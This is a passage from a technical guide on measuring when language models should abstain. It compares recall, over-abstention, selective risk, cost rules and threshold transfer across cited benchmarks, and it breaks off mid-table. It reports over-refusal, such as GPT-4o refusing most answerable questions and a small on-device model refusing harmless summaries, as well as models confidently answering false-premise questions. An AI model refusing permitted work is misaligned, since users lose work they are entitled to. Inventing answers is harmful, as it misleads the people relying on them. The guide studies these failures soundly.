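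| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 324 | 513 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 36 | 57 |
| Answerable, abstained | 240 | 30 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 40 | 120 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 360 | 280 |

### The basic rates

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines abstention recall and the over-abstention rate as averages of *y*(*q*), which is 1 if the model abstains on question *q* and 0 if it doesn't. The tester therefore has to decide whether hedged replies count as abstentions before calculating either rate.

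| Metric | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Abstentions on unanswerable items ÷ unanswerable items | 90% | 70% |
| Over-abstention rate | Abstentions on answerable items ÷ answerable items | 40% | 5% |
| Abstention precision | Abstentions on unanswerable items ÷ all abstentions | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on answered, answerable items | Right answers ÷ answerable items answered | 90% | 90% |
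| Coverage | Items answered ÷ all items | 40% | 69% |
| Selective risk | Errors ÷ items answered | 19% | 26% |

Model A is better on recall and selective risk, and Model B is better on over-abstention and precision. The developer of either model could make it look better, using accurate numbers, by reporting only the metrics that favor it.

Abstention recall and the over-abstention rate are informative only as a pair, because a program that abstains on everything has perfect recall and one that answers everything never over-abstains. Neither rate measures whether the answers are right, so a model that misread every legible total could still have an ideal score on both.

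Accuracy on answered items has two versions that people easily confuse. The first counts only answerable items, and both models get 90% of the ones they answer right, which suggests that they read equally well. The second also counts every answer to an unanswerable item as an error, which lowers accuracy to 81% for Model A and 74% for Model B. This second version equals 100% minus selective risk. Both versions ignore the items on which the model abstained, so a model can raise its accuracy by answering only the cleanest invoices.

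Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted. Itai and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench uses precision to account for over-abstention and does not report the over-abstention rate directly. Precision can stay the same while that rate rises. Suppose a new system prompt raises a model's warranted abstentions from 100 to 200 and its unwarranted ones from 20 to 40. Precision stays at 83%, but the model now declines to answer twice as many answerable items. When AbstentionBench tested a system prompt, it found no significant rise in unwarranted abstentions as a share of all abstentions, which does not rule out a rise in the over-abstention rate.

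### How the mix of items changes the result

Testers usually include plenty of unanswerable items, because recall is hard to estimate from a handful. A real inbox may contain few of them. If *u* is the share of unanswerable items, *R* the abstention recall and *O* the over-abstention rate, then

precision = *uR* / (*uR* + (1 − *u*)*O*)

The table shows the same two models on a batch with only 5% of the totals lost, assuming their behaviour on each kind of item stays the same.

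| | Model A, 40% unanswerable | Model A, 5% unanswerable | Model B, 40% unanswerable | Model B, 5% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Over-abstention rate | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Abstention precision | 60% | 11% | 90% | 42% |
| Selective risk | 19% | 11% | 26% | 11% |

In the second batch, eight or nine of every ten invoices that Model A sends back are legible, so the clerks would probably stop taking its warnings seriously. Model A's advantage in selective risk also nearly disappears, because this batch has few lost totals for Model B to invent.

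Recall and the over-abstention rate don't depend on the proportion of corrupted inputs, so they transfer better from a test to a workplace. A tester who knows roughly how often totals are lost in practice can use them to estimate the other metrics.

### Scores that combine both failures

The F1 score is a common way to combine precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Model A scores 72% and Model B scores 79%. Because F1 includes precision, it also depends on the mix.

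On RefusalBench-NQ, the set with one passage per question, Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. If the second figure is taken as exactly 60%, the F1 for detecting unanswerable items is about 85%. A program that refused everything would get 80%, because two thirds of the items are unanswerable. Muhamed and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high F1 to extreme caution.

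Some of GPT-4o's false refusals may have been defensible, because about 89 of the 536 answerable items contain low-intensity false premises, and their labels conflict with the test prompt. Even if GPT-4o refused all of these, it would still have refused about 52% of the remaining answerable items.

An F1 score can also favour the opposite extreme. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the public wiki for the video game Minecraft. The models could search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions are about facts on those pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones are about things that first appeared in the wiki later, such as copper horse armour. They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

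Thakur and colleagues report a "balanced F1" for each configuration. Their published values match the formula

2*a* / (*a* + 2 − *R*)

where *a* is the share of answerable questions that the model attempts and *R* is abstention recall. This is the F1 for the decision to answer, worked out as if the two kinds of question were equally common. The balancing removes the dependence on the mix, but a model that answers everything still gets 67%, while one that always abstains gets 0%.

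Two models with one search per question show how much the score can conceal. The over-abstention rates are 100% minus the reported attempt rates.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced F1 | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Abstention recall | 87.7% | 59.0% |
| Over-abstention rate | 21.3% | 2.0% |

These are roughly real-world examples of Models A and B. They have almost the same F1 and almost the same accuracy when they answer, but GPT-5 nano misses over three times as many warranted abstentions as Gemini, and Gemini declines to answer about ten times as many answerable questions.

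Gemini's 21.3% over-abstention rate may include some warranted abstentions, because the search found the intended passage for only 91.0% of the answerable questions. Under a careful-reader standard, the other 9% would count as unanswerable unless another passage supplied the fact. Missing passages could therefore explain part of Gemini's over-abstention, but hardly most of it.

### The risk–coverage curve and its area

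All these rates describe a model at one level of caution, whereas a risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the model becomes more or less cautious. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident, then works down the list and records the selective risk at each level of coverage. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage.

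Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. If confidence carries no information, the risk is about the same at every level of coverage and the area equals the overall error rate.

The averaging can hide the part of the curve that a firm would use. Suppose System C is wrong on 10% of items, whatever its confidence, while System D makes no mistakes on its most confident half and is wrong on 65% of the rest. Both have an area under the curve of about 10%. If the firm can pay clerks to read half the invoices, System D handles the other half without error, while System C still gets 10% of its half wrong. If the firm needs the system to answer every invoice, System D is wrong on 32.5% of them and System C on 10%. Reporting the coverage at one or two levels of risk that the firm would accept is more useful.

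The area also depends on the share of unanswerable items, since any answer to one of those is an error. Take a perfect reader that ranks every answerable item above every unanswerable one. With a share *u* of unanswerable items, its area is

*u* + (1 − *u*) ln(1 − *u*)

This minimum is 9.4% when 40% of the items are unanswerable and 0.1% when 5% are, so a tester can compare areas from different test sets only after subtracting each set's minimum from its area.

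A more basic problem is that the curve measures confidence scores, and a model that ranks its answers well may still never abstain. This happens on OMD-Bench, the test with replaced video, sound and text. Al Nazi and colleagues report the area under the curve for several models, and the table compares two of them on the synthetic items with step-by-step reasoning. The overall error rates are calculated from the accuracy figures for each level of corruption.

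| | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen3-Omni Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained with two channels replaced | 4.7% | 28.4% |
| Abstained with all three replaced | 12.7% | 69.0% |
| Overall error rate | 29% | 22% |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 7.4% | 20.9% |

VideoLLaMA2 made more errors and almost never abstained, yet its area is about a third of Qwen's. Qwen's average confidence was 100.0% at every level of corruption, so its ranking was almost uninformative and its area is close to its error rate. VideoLLaMA2's average confidence fell only from 99.9% to 99.1%, but even tiny differences in confidence can produce a useful ranking.

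Which model is better depends on how the firm would use it. VideoLLaMA2's small area would help a developer who can read the model's confidence and set a threshold on it. It would not help someone who sees only the replies, who would get a confident answer to nearly nine in ten of the items that no longer contain any information to support an answer.

### Putting a price on errors

Whether Model A or Model B is better depends on how bad a wrong payment is. One way to express this is to give each model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for an error. Model A, with 324 right answers and 76 errors, scores 324 − 76*k*. Model B, with 513 right answers and 177 errors, scores 513 − 177*k*. The scores are equal when 189 = 101*k*, which makes *k* about 1.87.

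| Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 513 | 0 |
| 1 | 248 | 336 | 0 |
| 1.87 | 182 | 182 | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | −18 | 0 |
| 5 | −56 | −372 | 0 |

Model B is better when the penalty for an error is low, and Model A is better when it is high. Above a penalty of about 4.3, both do worse than a program that never answers. Testers should include that last column, because without it the winning model may look useful even when the firm would be better off not using it.

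The crossover also depends on the proportion of unanswerable items. In the batch with 5% unanswerable items, Model B stays ahead until the penalty reaches about 6.9. A ranking of models by total score can therefore change with the penalty or this proportion, so both should be reported with it.

The same scoring gives a rule for single items. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when

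*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty *k* for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is 4, it should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. This is DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation rule with their cost ratio *R* set to 1 + *k*. The 1 is added because a model that abstains also gives up the point for a right answer.

The rule depends on the actual probability that an answer is correct, and a model's stated confidence may be far from it. A model that reports 99% confidence on every item would answer all of them until the penalty reached 99.

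### When deferring is worth it

So far abstaining has had a fixed value, but a deferral takes up a person's time and the person can also be wrong. Let *L* be the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the probability that the reviewer gets it wrong. If the model answers, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it defers, the expected loss is *c* + *hL*. It should defer when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*

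or, after dividing by *L* and rearranging, when

*p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*

Suppose a wrong payment costs 20 times as much as a review, so *L* is 20 and *c* is 1, and clerks get 2% of clean invoices wrong. The model should defer when it is less than 93% sure. If the invoices are badly scanned and the clerks' error rate rises to 10%, the threshold drops to 85%, because the clerks' review is less useful. But *p* will usually fall too, so the model may still defer more often overall.

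The rule can miss better options because it compares only guessing with deferring to a clerk who sees the same page. If a digit is completely blotted, the clerk also has to guess, and is wrong nine times in ten. The threshold is then 5%, and the model's guess is right 10% of the time, so under the rule it should guess. Guessing costs 18 on average and deferring costs 19. If the clerk phones the supplier instead, a review might cost 3 and still have a 2% error rate, for a total of 3.4. Leaving the bill unpaid until the supplier complains might cost 5. With more than two options, the model should take the one with the lowest expected cost, which here is the phone call.

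A tester using these thresholds should therefore measure *h* on corrupted items, with the tools and time the clerks will have. A figure from clean invoices would make deferral look better than it is.

We can also add up the costs over the whole test. Suppose every abstention by Models A and B goes to a clerk who can phone the supplier, and the review cost of 1 includes the call.

| | Clerks wrong 2% of the time | Clerks wrong 10% of the time |
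|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,360 | 3,320 |
| Model B | 3,974 | 4,470 |
| Every invoice goes to a clerk | 1,400 | 3,000 |

Sending every invoice to a clerk costs less than using either model, and Model A costs less than Model B. Model A was right on only 81% of the invoices it answered, below the 93% and 85% that the rule requires. Either model might still be worth using with a stricter threshold, if its confidence is good enough to identify the invoices it is likely to get right.

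### Matching the human abstention rate

Another approach compares how often the model abstains with how often people do. Al Nazi and colleagues call their version the abstention calibration error. For each level of corruption, they take the difference between the model's abstention rate and the human rate and ignore its sign. They then average the four differences:

ACE = ¼ × Σ |model rate − human rate|, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 replaced channels

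A score of 0 means the rates match at every level. The table shows results for two models on the synthetic items, without step-by-step reasoning. All figures except those in the last row are abstention rates.

| Channels replaced | People | Gemini 2.0 | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| One | 0.0% | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| Two | 1.2% | 43.8% | 5.0% |
| Three | 97.6% | 81.4% | 14.9% |
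| Abstention calibration error | – | 21.1 | 22.4 |

Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 have nearly equal errors, although most of Gemini's error comes from abstaining too often and almost all of VideoLLaMA2's comes from abstaining too rarely. Averaging the signed differences gives +13 points for Gemini and −19 for VideoLLaMA2, which at least shows the direction of each model's error.

The near tie also depends on the weights. The formula counts each level equally, but there are three ways to replace one channel and three ways to replace two, so those levels have three times as many items as the others. If every item counts equally, Gemini's error rises to about 25.8 and VideoLLaMA2's drops to about 12.8. Neither weighting is obviously right, and seeing only one could mislead a reader about how the models compare.

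The error can fall even when a model becomes more dangerous. Step-by-step reasoning eliminated many of Gemini 2.0's warranted abstentions, but its error still fell from 21.1 to 19.5 because its needless abstentions decreased by slightly more.

Ignoring the sign can also confuse careful readers. With two channels replaced, Gemini 2.5, the model with the lowest error, abstained on 20.0% of the synthetic items and people on 1.2%, so it abstained far too often. Al Nazi and colleagues write that it substantially under-abstains when two or three channels are replaced, but that is true only with three.

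A model can match the target abstention rate while abstaining on the wrong items. People abstained on nine of the 765 synthetic items with two channels replaced. A model that abstained on nine different items would match that rate but be wrong on 18 items. Of the 1,000 invoices, 40% are unanswerable. A program that ignored their contents and abstained on a random 40% would match the ideal rate, but its abstention recall and over-abstention rate would both be about 40%. Abstention rates are useful for spotting a model that abstains far too often or too rarely, but the main results should compare abstentions item by item.

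### Whether one failure has to be traded for the other

A single score for general caution can hide differences in how models fail. Muhamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between false and missed refusals across models on RefusalBench-NQ, and conclude that models face a trade-off between being too cautious and too permissive. But at that correlation, one rate accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the other, so models with the same rate of missed refusals can still differ in how often they refuse legible pages. A correlation across models also doesn't establish what would happen to one model if its developer made it more cautious.

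Thakur and colleagues compared three models trained specifically to abstain with the ordinary models they came from. In the clearest case, Trust-Align 3B had an abstention recall of 89.3% with one search per question, against 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, an over-abstention rate of 56.4%. Its score under the balanced F1 formula would be about 57%, lower than that of a model that never abstains.

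Thakur and colleagues plotted recall against the attempt rate for all the configurations. The three trained models lay on or near the edge of what the others had already achieved, so the training had made them more cautious without making them clearly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Judged by recall alone, the training would have looked like a great success.

Better evidence, by contrast, improved both rates. When the models could search the wiki once, average recall rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the average attempt rate on answerable questions rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. Both rates rose in 33 of the 40 configurations. So reducing one failure doesn't have to increase the other, at least when the starting point is as poor as it was without a search.

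When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, average recall fell to 46.4%, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 68.5% to 69.3%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement and might well have released the change.

A fair way to compare cautious and bold models is to fix one rate and compare the other. Thakur and colleagues look for the configuration with the highest recall among those that attempt at least 95% of the answerable questions. Without a search, the best is Qwen3 32B, at 21.0%. With one search, it is Gemma 4 31B, at 83.3%, although that model had also checked the questions for the test, which may have helped it. For Models A and B, the tester would lower Model A's threshold until it abstained on 5% of the answerable invoices, like Model B, and then measure its recall again. The two models could be equally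 good at recognising lost totals.

In a third kind of reply, the model denies the question's premise. One reply to a question about copper horse armour was that it was not a recognised item and would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues don't count such a premise denial as a correct abstention, because the model had no way to verify that the item didn't exist. With one search, premise denials made up 13.8% of the replies to unanswerable questions. Counting them as abstentions changed the findings on reasoning and release date, but not those on searching. For an invoice with a missing second page, the equivalent would be "This supplier offers no discount." That answer sounds careful but is unsupported, and a firm that relies on it could overpay.

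### A model that failed both ways

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple lets developers run on its devices. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions built on false premises, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. It also refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, including emails and news articles. Three other small models refused none of those texts and answered between 7.3% and 26.4% of the false-premise questions, but they ran on servers, so the comparison is not exact.

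The two failures occurred on different tasks. The audit also included 150 ordinary questions that had answers, and the model refused only one of them (0.7%). Judged on questions alone, the model abstains too little. Combining the ordinary questions with the texts to summarise would give an over-abstention rate of 12.6%, which describes neither task. That rate wouldn't help a firm that wanted both summaries and answers and so needed to know about both problems.

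The refusals to summarise may also have a different cause. Apple's more permissive setting for safety checks left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 18.4% compared with 18.8%. An overly strict setting is therefore a less likely explanation, but some other safety check could still be responsible. The texts were complete, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the model handles damaged ones.

A threshold on the model's stated confidence would not have fixed either problem. Its average confidence on factual questions was 98.8%, and it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues had more success asking the same question five times and abstaining if the answers disagreed. This cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the answered questions from 43% to 83%. Such an accuracy gain has to be weighed against the loss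 of coverage, since a model that abstains more will often look more accurate on the questions it still answers.

### What to report

Pooling clean and noisy input can hide the effect of corruption, even when the tester reports recall and the over-abstention rate. Suppose half of the 600 answerable invoices are clean and half are misspelled. If Model A's 240 needless abstentions are split evenly between the two halves, the model is generally too cautious. If they are all in the misspelled half, it is refusing 80% of those legible invoices because they look damaged. The overall rate is 40% in both cases, but the difference between the noisy and clean rates shows how much the damage contributes.

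The table lists the minimum a reader needs to judge a result. Each rate should come with its raw counts and a 95% interval that accounts for items that share a source document.

| Report | Calculated over | Broken down by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items and source documents | The whole test | The four cells |
| Abstention recall | Unanswerable items | Clean and noisy input, corruption family |
| Over-abstention rate | Answerable items | Clean and noisy input, corruption family, task |
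| Accuracy | Answerable items that the model answered | Clean and noisy input |
| Coverage and selective risk | All items; answered items | The mix in the test and the mix expected in use |
| Deferrals and clarifying questions | All items | Answerable and unanswerable |
| Hedged answers, unexplained refusals and unsupported denials | All items | Answerable and unanswerable |
| Reviewers' error rate | A sample of deferred items | Clean and noisy input |
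| Total cost | All items | At least two error costs, beside the cost of deferring everything and of answering everything |

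## Testing transfer to new corruption types and domains

A tester tunes the prompt and the threshold on the kinds of damage in the test set, but the firm will later receive other kinds. For example, a bookkeeping system tuned on typing errors may have to read faxes, or the firm may start using it on contracts. The tester estimates how the system will perform in such cases by leaving some kinds of damage and some kinds of document out of the tuning, then testing on them.

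### Leaving out one family at a time

In leave-one-family-out testing, the tester tunes on all corruption families but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each of the seven families used so far has been left out once. Tuning covers everything the tester adjusts, including the prompt's wording and examples, the threshold, and any training. A tester who reads the failures on scanning errors and then adds a sentence about scans to the prompt has tuned on scanning errors. One family is therefore worth setting aside, unexamined, until the prompt is final.

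Some families of corruption are similar. Typing and scanning errors both garble characters, so leaving out only scanning errors is an easy test for a system tuned on typing errors. An extra round that leaves out both is harder and probably more realistic. The tester also needs to separate the source documents, and can do this by tuning on one half, testing on the other, and then swapping them.

The tester can hold out domains in the same way. If the test set covers invoices, contracts, medical letters and customer emails, the tester tunes on three and tests on the fourth. To test on a new family and a new domain at once, the tester tests on each of the 28 combinations of family and domain after tuning on the other six families in the other three domains. This takes almost no extra compute if only the threshold changes, because the tester can store every reply with its confidence and apply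 any threshold later. If the prompt changes, the tester has to generate new replies, and if the method involves training, they have to train a new model each round.

The table shows a hypothetical round that holds out scanning errors and medical letters. "Transferred" means the tester set the threshold on items from the other corruption families and domains, and "ceiling" means the tester set it on items of the target kind.

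| Noisy test items | Recall, transferred | Recall, ceiling | Over-abstention, transferred | Over-abstention, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, known domains | 84% | – | 6% | – |
| Scanning errors, known domains | 62% | 82% | 5% | 11% |
| Known families, medical letters | 90% | 81% | 22% | 9% |
| Scanning errors, medical letters | 45% | 78% | 6% | 19% |

Scanning errors alone lower recall by 22 points, and medical letters alone raise it by six. If the two effects added up, recall on scanned medical letters would be 68%, but it is 45%. Testing corruption families and domains separately would have missed this interaction. Results on clean items need the same breakdown, since a threshold tuned on damaged invoices may make the system decline intact letters.

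The ceiling shows how much of a poor result comes from the transfer. On scanning errors in known domains, a better threshold would raise recall from 62% to 82% but would also increase over-abstention. The remaining 18% would be missed even with a threshold set for that kind of page. The tester should choose the ceiling's threshold by the same rule as the transferred one, for example the lowest total penalty for errors, and on different documents from those in the final test. Setting the ceiling's threshold also takes about as many labelled items as the original tuning. With too few, the ceiling can come out below the transferred result.

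Each domain needs its own 97 documents to keep the margin of error for one family near ten points, so four domains need 388, even if every document is damaged in all seven ways. A firm that can't collect that many can merge related families or accept wider margins, but it should still publish the result for each family, because the average over seven families could look fine even if the model fails badly on one.

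### An outdated threshold or a lost ranking

A threshold can fail on a new family for two different reasons. In the table, a model reads 100 pages of each kind, and any answer to an unanswerable page counts as wrong. The firm wants at least 95% of the answers it uses to be right.

| Confidence | Tuning families | Scanning errors | Blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 right, 0 wrong | 25 right, 0 wrong | 20 right, 5 wrong |
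| 0.90 | 24 right, 1 wrong | 15 right, 10 wrong | 20 right, 5 wrong |
| 0.80 | 13 right, 12 wrong | 8 right, 17 wrong | 20 right, 5 wrong |
| 0.70 | 5 right, 20 wrong | 2 right, 23 wrong | 20 right, 5 wrong |

On the tuning families, a threshold of 0.90 gives 49 correct answers out of 50. On each new family it gives 40 out of 50, so the two look equally bad if only accuracy is reported. But on scanning errors, correct answers still have higher confidence than wrong ones, and raising the threshold to 0.99 leaves 25 answers, all of them correct. Retuning therefore fixes the outdated threshold for scanning errors, though coverage falls from 50% to 25%.

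No confidence threshold helps on the photographs, because 80% of the answers are right at every level of confidence. The model reads the photographs better than the scans overall, with 80 right answers against 50, but its confidence no longer indicates which answers to trust. The firm would need a different confidence score, a better model or sharper photographs.

The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.88 for the scans and 0.50 for the photographs, which is no better than chance. Like the area under the risk–coverage curve, the AUROC averages over all thresholds, so the tester should also look for a single threshold that meets the target and still leaves a useful number of answers.

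The distinction is less clear when the firm receives both kinds of page. Suppose half the pages come from the tuning families and half are scans. At a threshold of 0.90, 89 of 100 answers are right, which misses the target. At 0.99, the firm can use only 50 answers, all of them right. With a threshold of 0.90 for the familiar pages and 0.99 for the scans, it could use 75 answers, of which 74 are right. Confidence ranks answers well within each group but less well across the two, because a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a different accuracy on each kind of page. To use two thresholds, the firm needs a way to tell which kind of page it has received.

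Kamath and colleagues made this point about domains in 2020, and their experiment is an early model for transfer testing. They used Wikipedia questions and five other sources. In each round, the developer could tune on one of the five and the test included another, which gives 20 ordered pairs. This is a harder test than letting the developer tune on all but one of the five.

The table shows how many questions each system could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over the 20 pairs. The calibrator is the separate program that predicts the model's mistakes from the passage length, the answer length, and the model's five highest probabilities.

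| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Own probabilities, model also trained on the known foreign source | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on Wikipedia questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on Wikipedia and the known foreign source | 56.1% | 29.4% |

Training a calibrator on examples from one foreign source helped on a different one, even when compared with a calibrator trained on the same total number of examples without foreign data. The benefit was modest, since 5.4 of the 7.8 points of coverage gained at 80% accuracy came without any foreign data. These figures also measure only how well each system ranked questions by confidence, because Kamath and colleagues used the test questions themselves to find the largest coverage that met the accuracy target. A developer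 has to set the threshold beforehand, so accuracy could fall below 80%.

### Typing errors and a promise of 95%

The most direct evidence on outdated thresholds comes from *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, October 2026), a preprint on "typed decision models". These are classifiers rather than chat models. They receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. Brom studied two of them, Jev 1.13 and Laya. Jev 1.13 is available only through its vendor's servers. Laya has open weights, and Brom tested it both as released and after further training on the task.

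The main task was to choose which of five possible intents matched a short spoken-style request, such as "open temperature". The system used the highest intent probability as its confidence and sent requests below the threshold to a person. The target, which Brom calls a promise, was for at least 95% of the decisions the system made alone to be right.

How the tester picks the threshold matters even before any input is damaged. The obvious method, taking the lowest threshold that reaches 95% accuracy on the tuning sample, tends to select one whose true accuracy is very close to 95%, and about half the time just below it. Brom ran 190 evaluations in which the tuning and test items came from the same source, some with other targets such as 90% or 99%, and this method missed the target in 147 of them.

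A stricter method, Learn then Test, kept it in all 190. It starts from the highest threshold and works down, passing each one only if results that good would have at most a 5% chance of occurring were the true accuracy below the target, and it stops at the first threshold that fails. For a target of 95%, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them are correct, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For 99% it needs 299. A tester who uses the obvious method may therefore blame a new corruption family for a failure that would have happened on familiar pages too. Running the threshold on fresh items from the known families guards against this.

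Brom's main measure is the violation rate, the share of thresholds at which fewer than 95% of the accepted decisions were right. For the noise experiment, Brom drew 1,000 tuning samples of clean requests, used each sample to choose a threshold, and applied all the thresholds to the same test requests. A violation rate of 75% means that 750 of the 1,000 thresholds missed the target, not that 75% of the decisions were wrong. A threshold that gives 94.9% accuracy on accepted decisions counts the same as one that gives 60%.

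Brom then corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, with either typing errors alone or a mixture of typing errors, swapped words, missing punctuation and missing accents, which made 12 conditions across English and Portuguese. The promise failed in 11 of the 12 for the further-trained Laya, with violation rates of 95% to 100%, and in nine for Jev, with rates of 13% to 81%. Learn then Test also failed, because its guarantee holds only if the test items are like the tuning items. The table shows the mixture at 10%, with thresholds from a rule nearly as strict as Learn then Test.

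| System | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Violation rate, clean | Violation rate, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, further trained | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, further trained | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
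| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Many of these failures were narrow. Jev got 94.8% of all the noisy English requests right, and its thresholds accepted over 99% of requests on clean English, so most of the failing thresholds probably missed the target by a fraction of a point. That is still a failure for a firm that has guaranteed 95% to a customer, but it is far from a collapse in accuracy caused by typos.

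On noisy Portuguese, Jev and the further-trained Laya were both 93.9% accurate, but Jev's violation rate was 15% and Laya's was 100%. This is probably because Laya was more accurate on the clean requests. At 97.3%, it met the target without declining anything, so its thresholds let through nearly every request, clean or noisy. Jev's accuracy on clean requests was close to 95%, so it needed thresholds that withheld its less certain decisions, and these gave it some protection against noise. High accuracy on clean tuning items can therefore leave a system less protected when inputs are noisy.

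A badly placed typing error could also change decisions made with high confidence. Brom searched for the single typing error that would most reduce the further-trained Laya's confidence in its decision, and that error changed the decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Three such errors changed 77.5%. Among the decisions that changed, the median probability of the original decision was 0.9999 before the errors were added. Turning "open temperature" into "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather query to playing music. The new decision had a probability of only 0.33, so a confidence threshold would have caught it, but in a Portuguese example the new, wrong decision had a probability of 0.92. Random errors do much less harm than errors chosen this way.

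Brom altered half of the training requests with random noise, which raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese requests from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Accuracy on clean requests did not fall. But the test used the same kinds of noise as the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit transfers to other kinds of corruption.

Brom is the only author of this preprint, and nearly all of its analyses are exploratory. Brom planned the noise, language and domain experiments in writing before running them, but did not treat them as confirmatory tests. Every request had its correct intent among the options, so the experiments measure selective risk and coverage but not whether a system abstains when the correct answer is missing. Choosing among five intents is also easier than reading a blotted invoice, as a chat model might have to do.

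### New languages and new subjects

Brom tested whether a threshold chosen in English still works in other languages, using the same requests in 52 regional language versions. For Jev, the 95% guarantee held in eight of the 51 other versions and failed in 43, with violation rates between 31% and 100%.

Nearly all of this is explained by what Brom calls slack, the margin by which accuracy on accepted decisions exceeds the target. In English, 96.2% of Jev's accepted decisions were right, which gave it 1.2 points of slack. Jev met the target in every version where its accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and missed it in every version where its accuracy fell by 1.2 or more. Its stated probabilities stayed close to its actual accuracy on average in all 52 versions, so a calibration check would not have revealed the failures. A tester can compute the slack from the tuning results alone and use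 it to estimate how far accuracy can fall before a threshold no longer meets the target.

Choosing a new threshold in each language fixed some of the failures. With a threshold from English, Laya as released met the guarantee in only one of the 51 versions. With Learn then Test applied to local requests, it met the guarantee in 35, but in the median version it then decided only 45 of every 1,000 requests itself. The further-trained model met the guarantee in 20 versions, up from six, with a median of 752 decisions per 1,000 requests. Brom checked the local thresholds on one fixed set of 1,000 requests per version, so the counts of 35 and 20 are rough.

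Those figures also show a weakness in the violation rate. If no threshold qualifies, the system decides nothing, and Brom counts the promise as kept. The violation rate, like abstention recall, should therefore be reported with the over-abstention rate, or at least with coverage.

Brom also followed simulated streams of requests whose content changed partway through. In one, five kinds of request absent from training began to arrive. With a fixed threshold, accuracy was below 95% in 94% of the later batches of 500 requests. Choosing a new threshold for each batch with Learn then Test reduced that share to 37%. In another stream, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, and the same method reduced the share from 96% to 21%. These large improvements required no retraining, but people had to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first stream and 572 in the second.

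The ranking itself was too weak on LIAR2, one of Brom's further domains, which contains political claims that fact-checkers rated on six levels. Given only the claim, Jev was right on 45% of its 20 most confident decisions, and the further-trained versions of Laya were right on 60% to 65%. No threshold could isolate a group that was 90% right, so the models declined every claim under every rule. The claim alone may not contain enough information to determine the rating, in which case no model could do much better. When Brom reduced the six levels to two, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident decisions were right.

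Results on Fake.Br, a set of real and fake Portuguese news articles, show why tests should sometimes combine a new corruption family with a new domain. Typing errors hardly affected the further-trained model, and the 95% guarantee still held. But the mixture of noise lowered its accuracy by 34 to 40 points. Removing punctuation accounted for nearly all of that drop, lowering accuracy by 34.3 points on its own, although it had made almost no difference on the short requests.

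The model had learned to rely on punctuation, because the fake articles contained more exclamation and quotation marks. A tester who removed punctuation only from short requests, and tested news only with typing errors, would have judged both kinds of corruption harmless. Training on articles without punctuation or capitals gave 93.1% accuracy on such text, compared with 60.6% for the original training. This time, the training also lowered accuracy on intact articles, from 98.3% to 90.9%.

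### Missing video frames and damaged images

With video, a tester can remove evidence in measured amounts. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames from each video in one run and only six in a second. It stated a confidence with each answer, and Ortiz counted only the answers that met a confidence threshold of 0.71.

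| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
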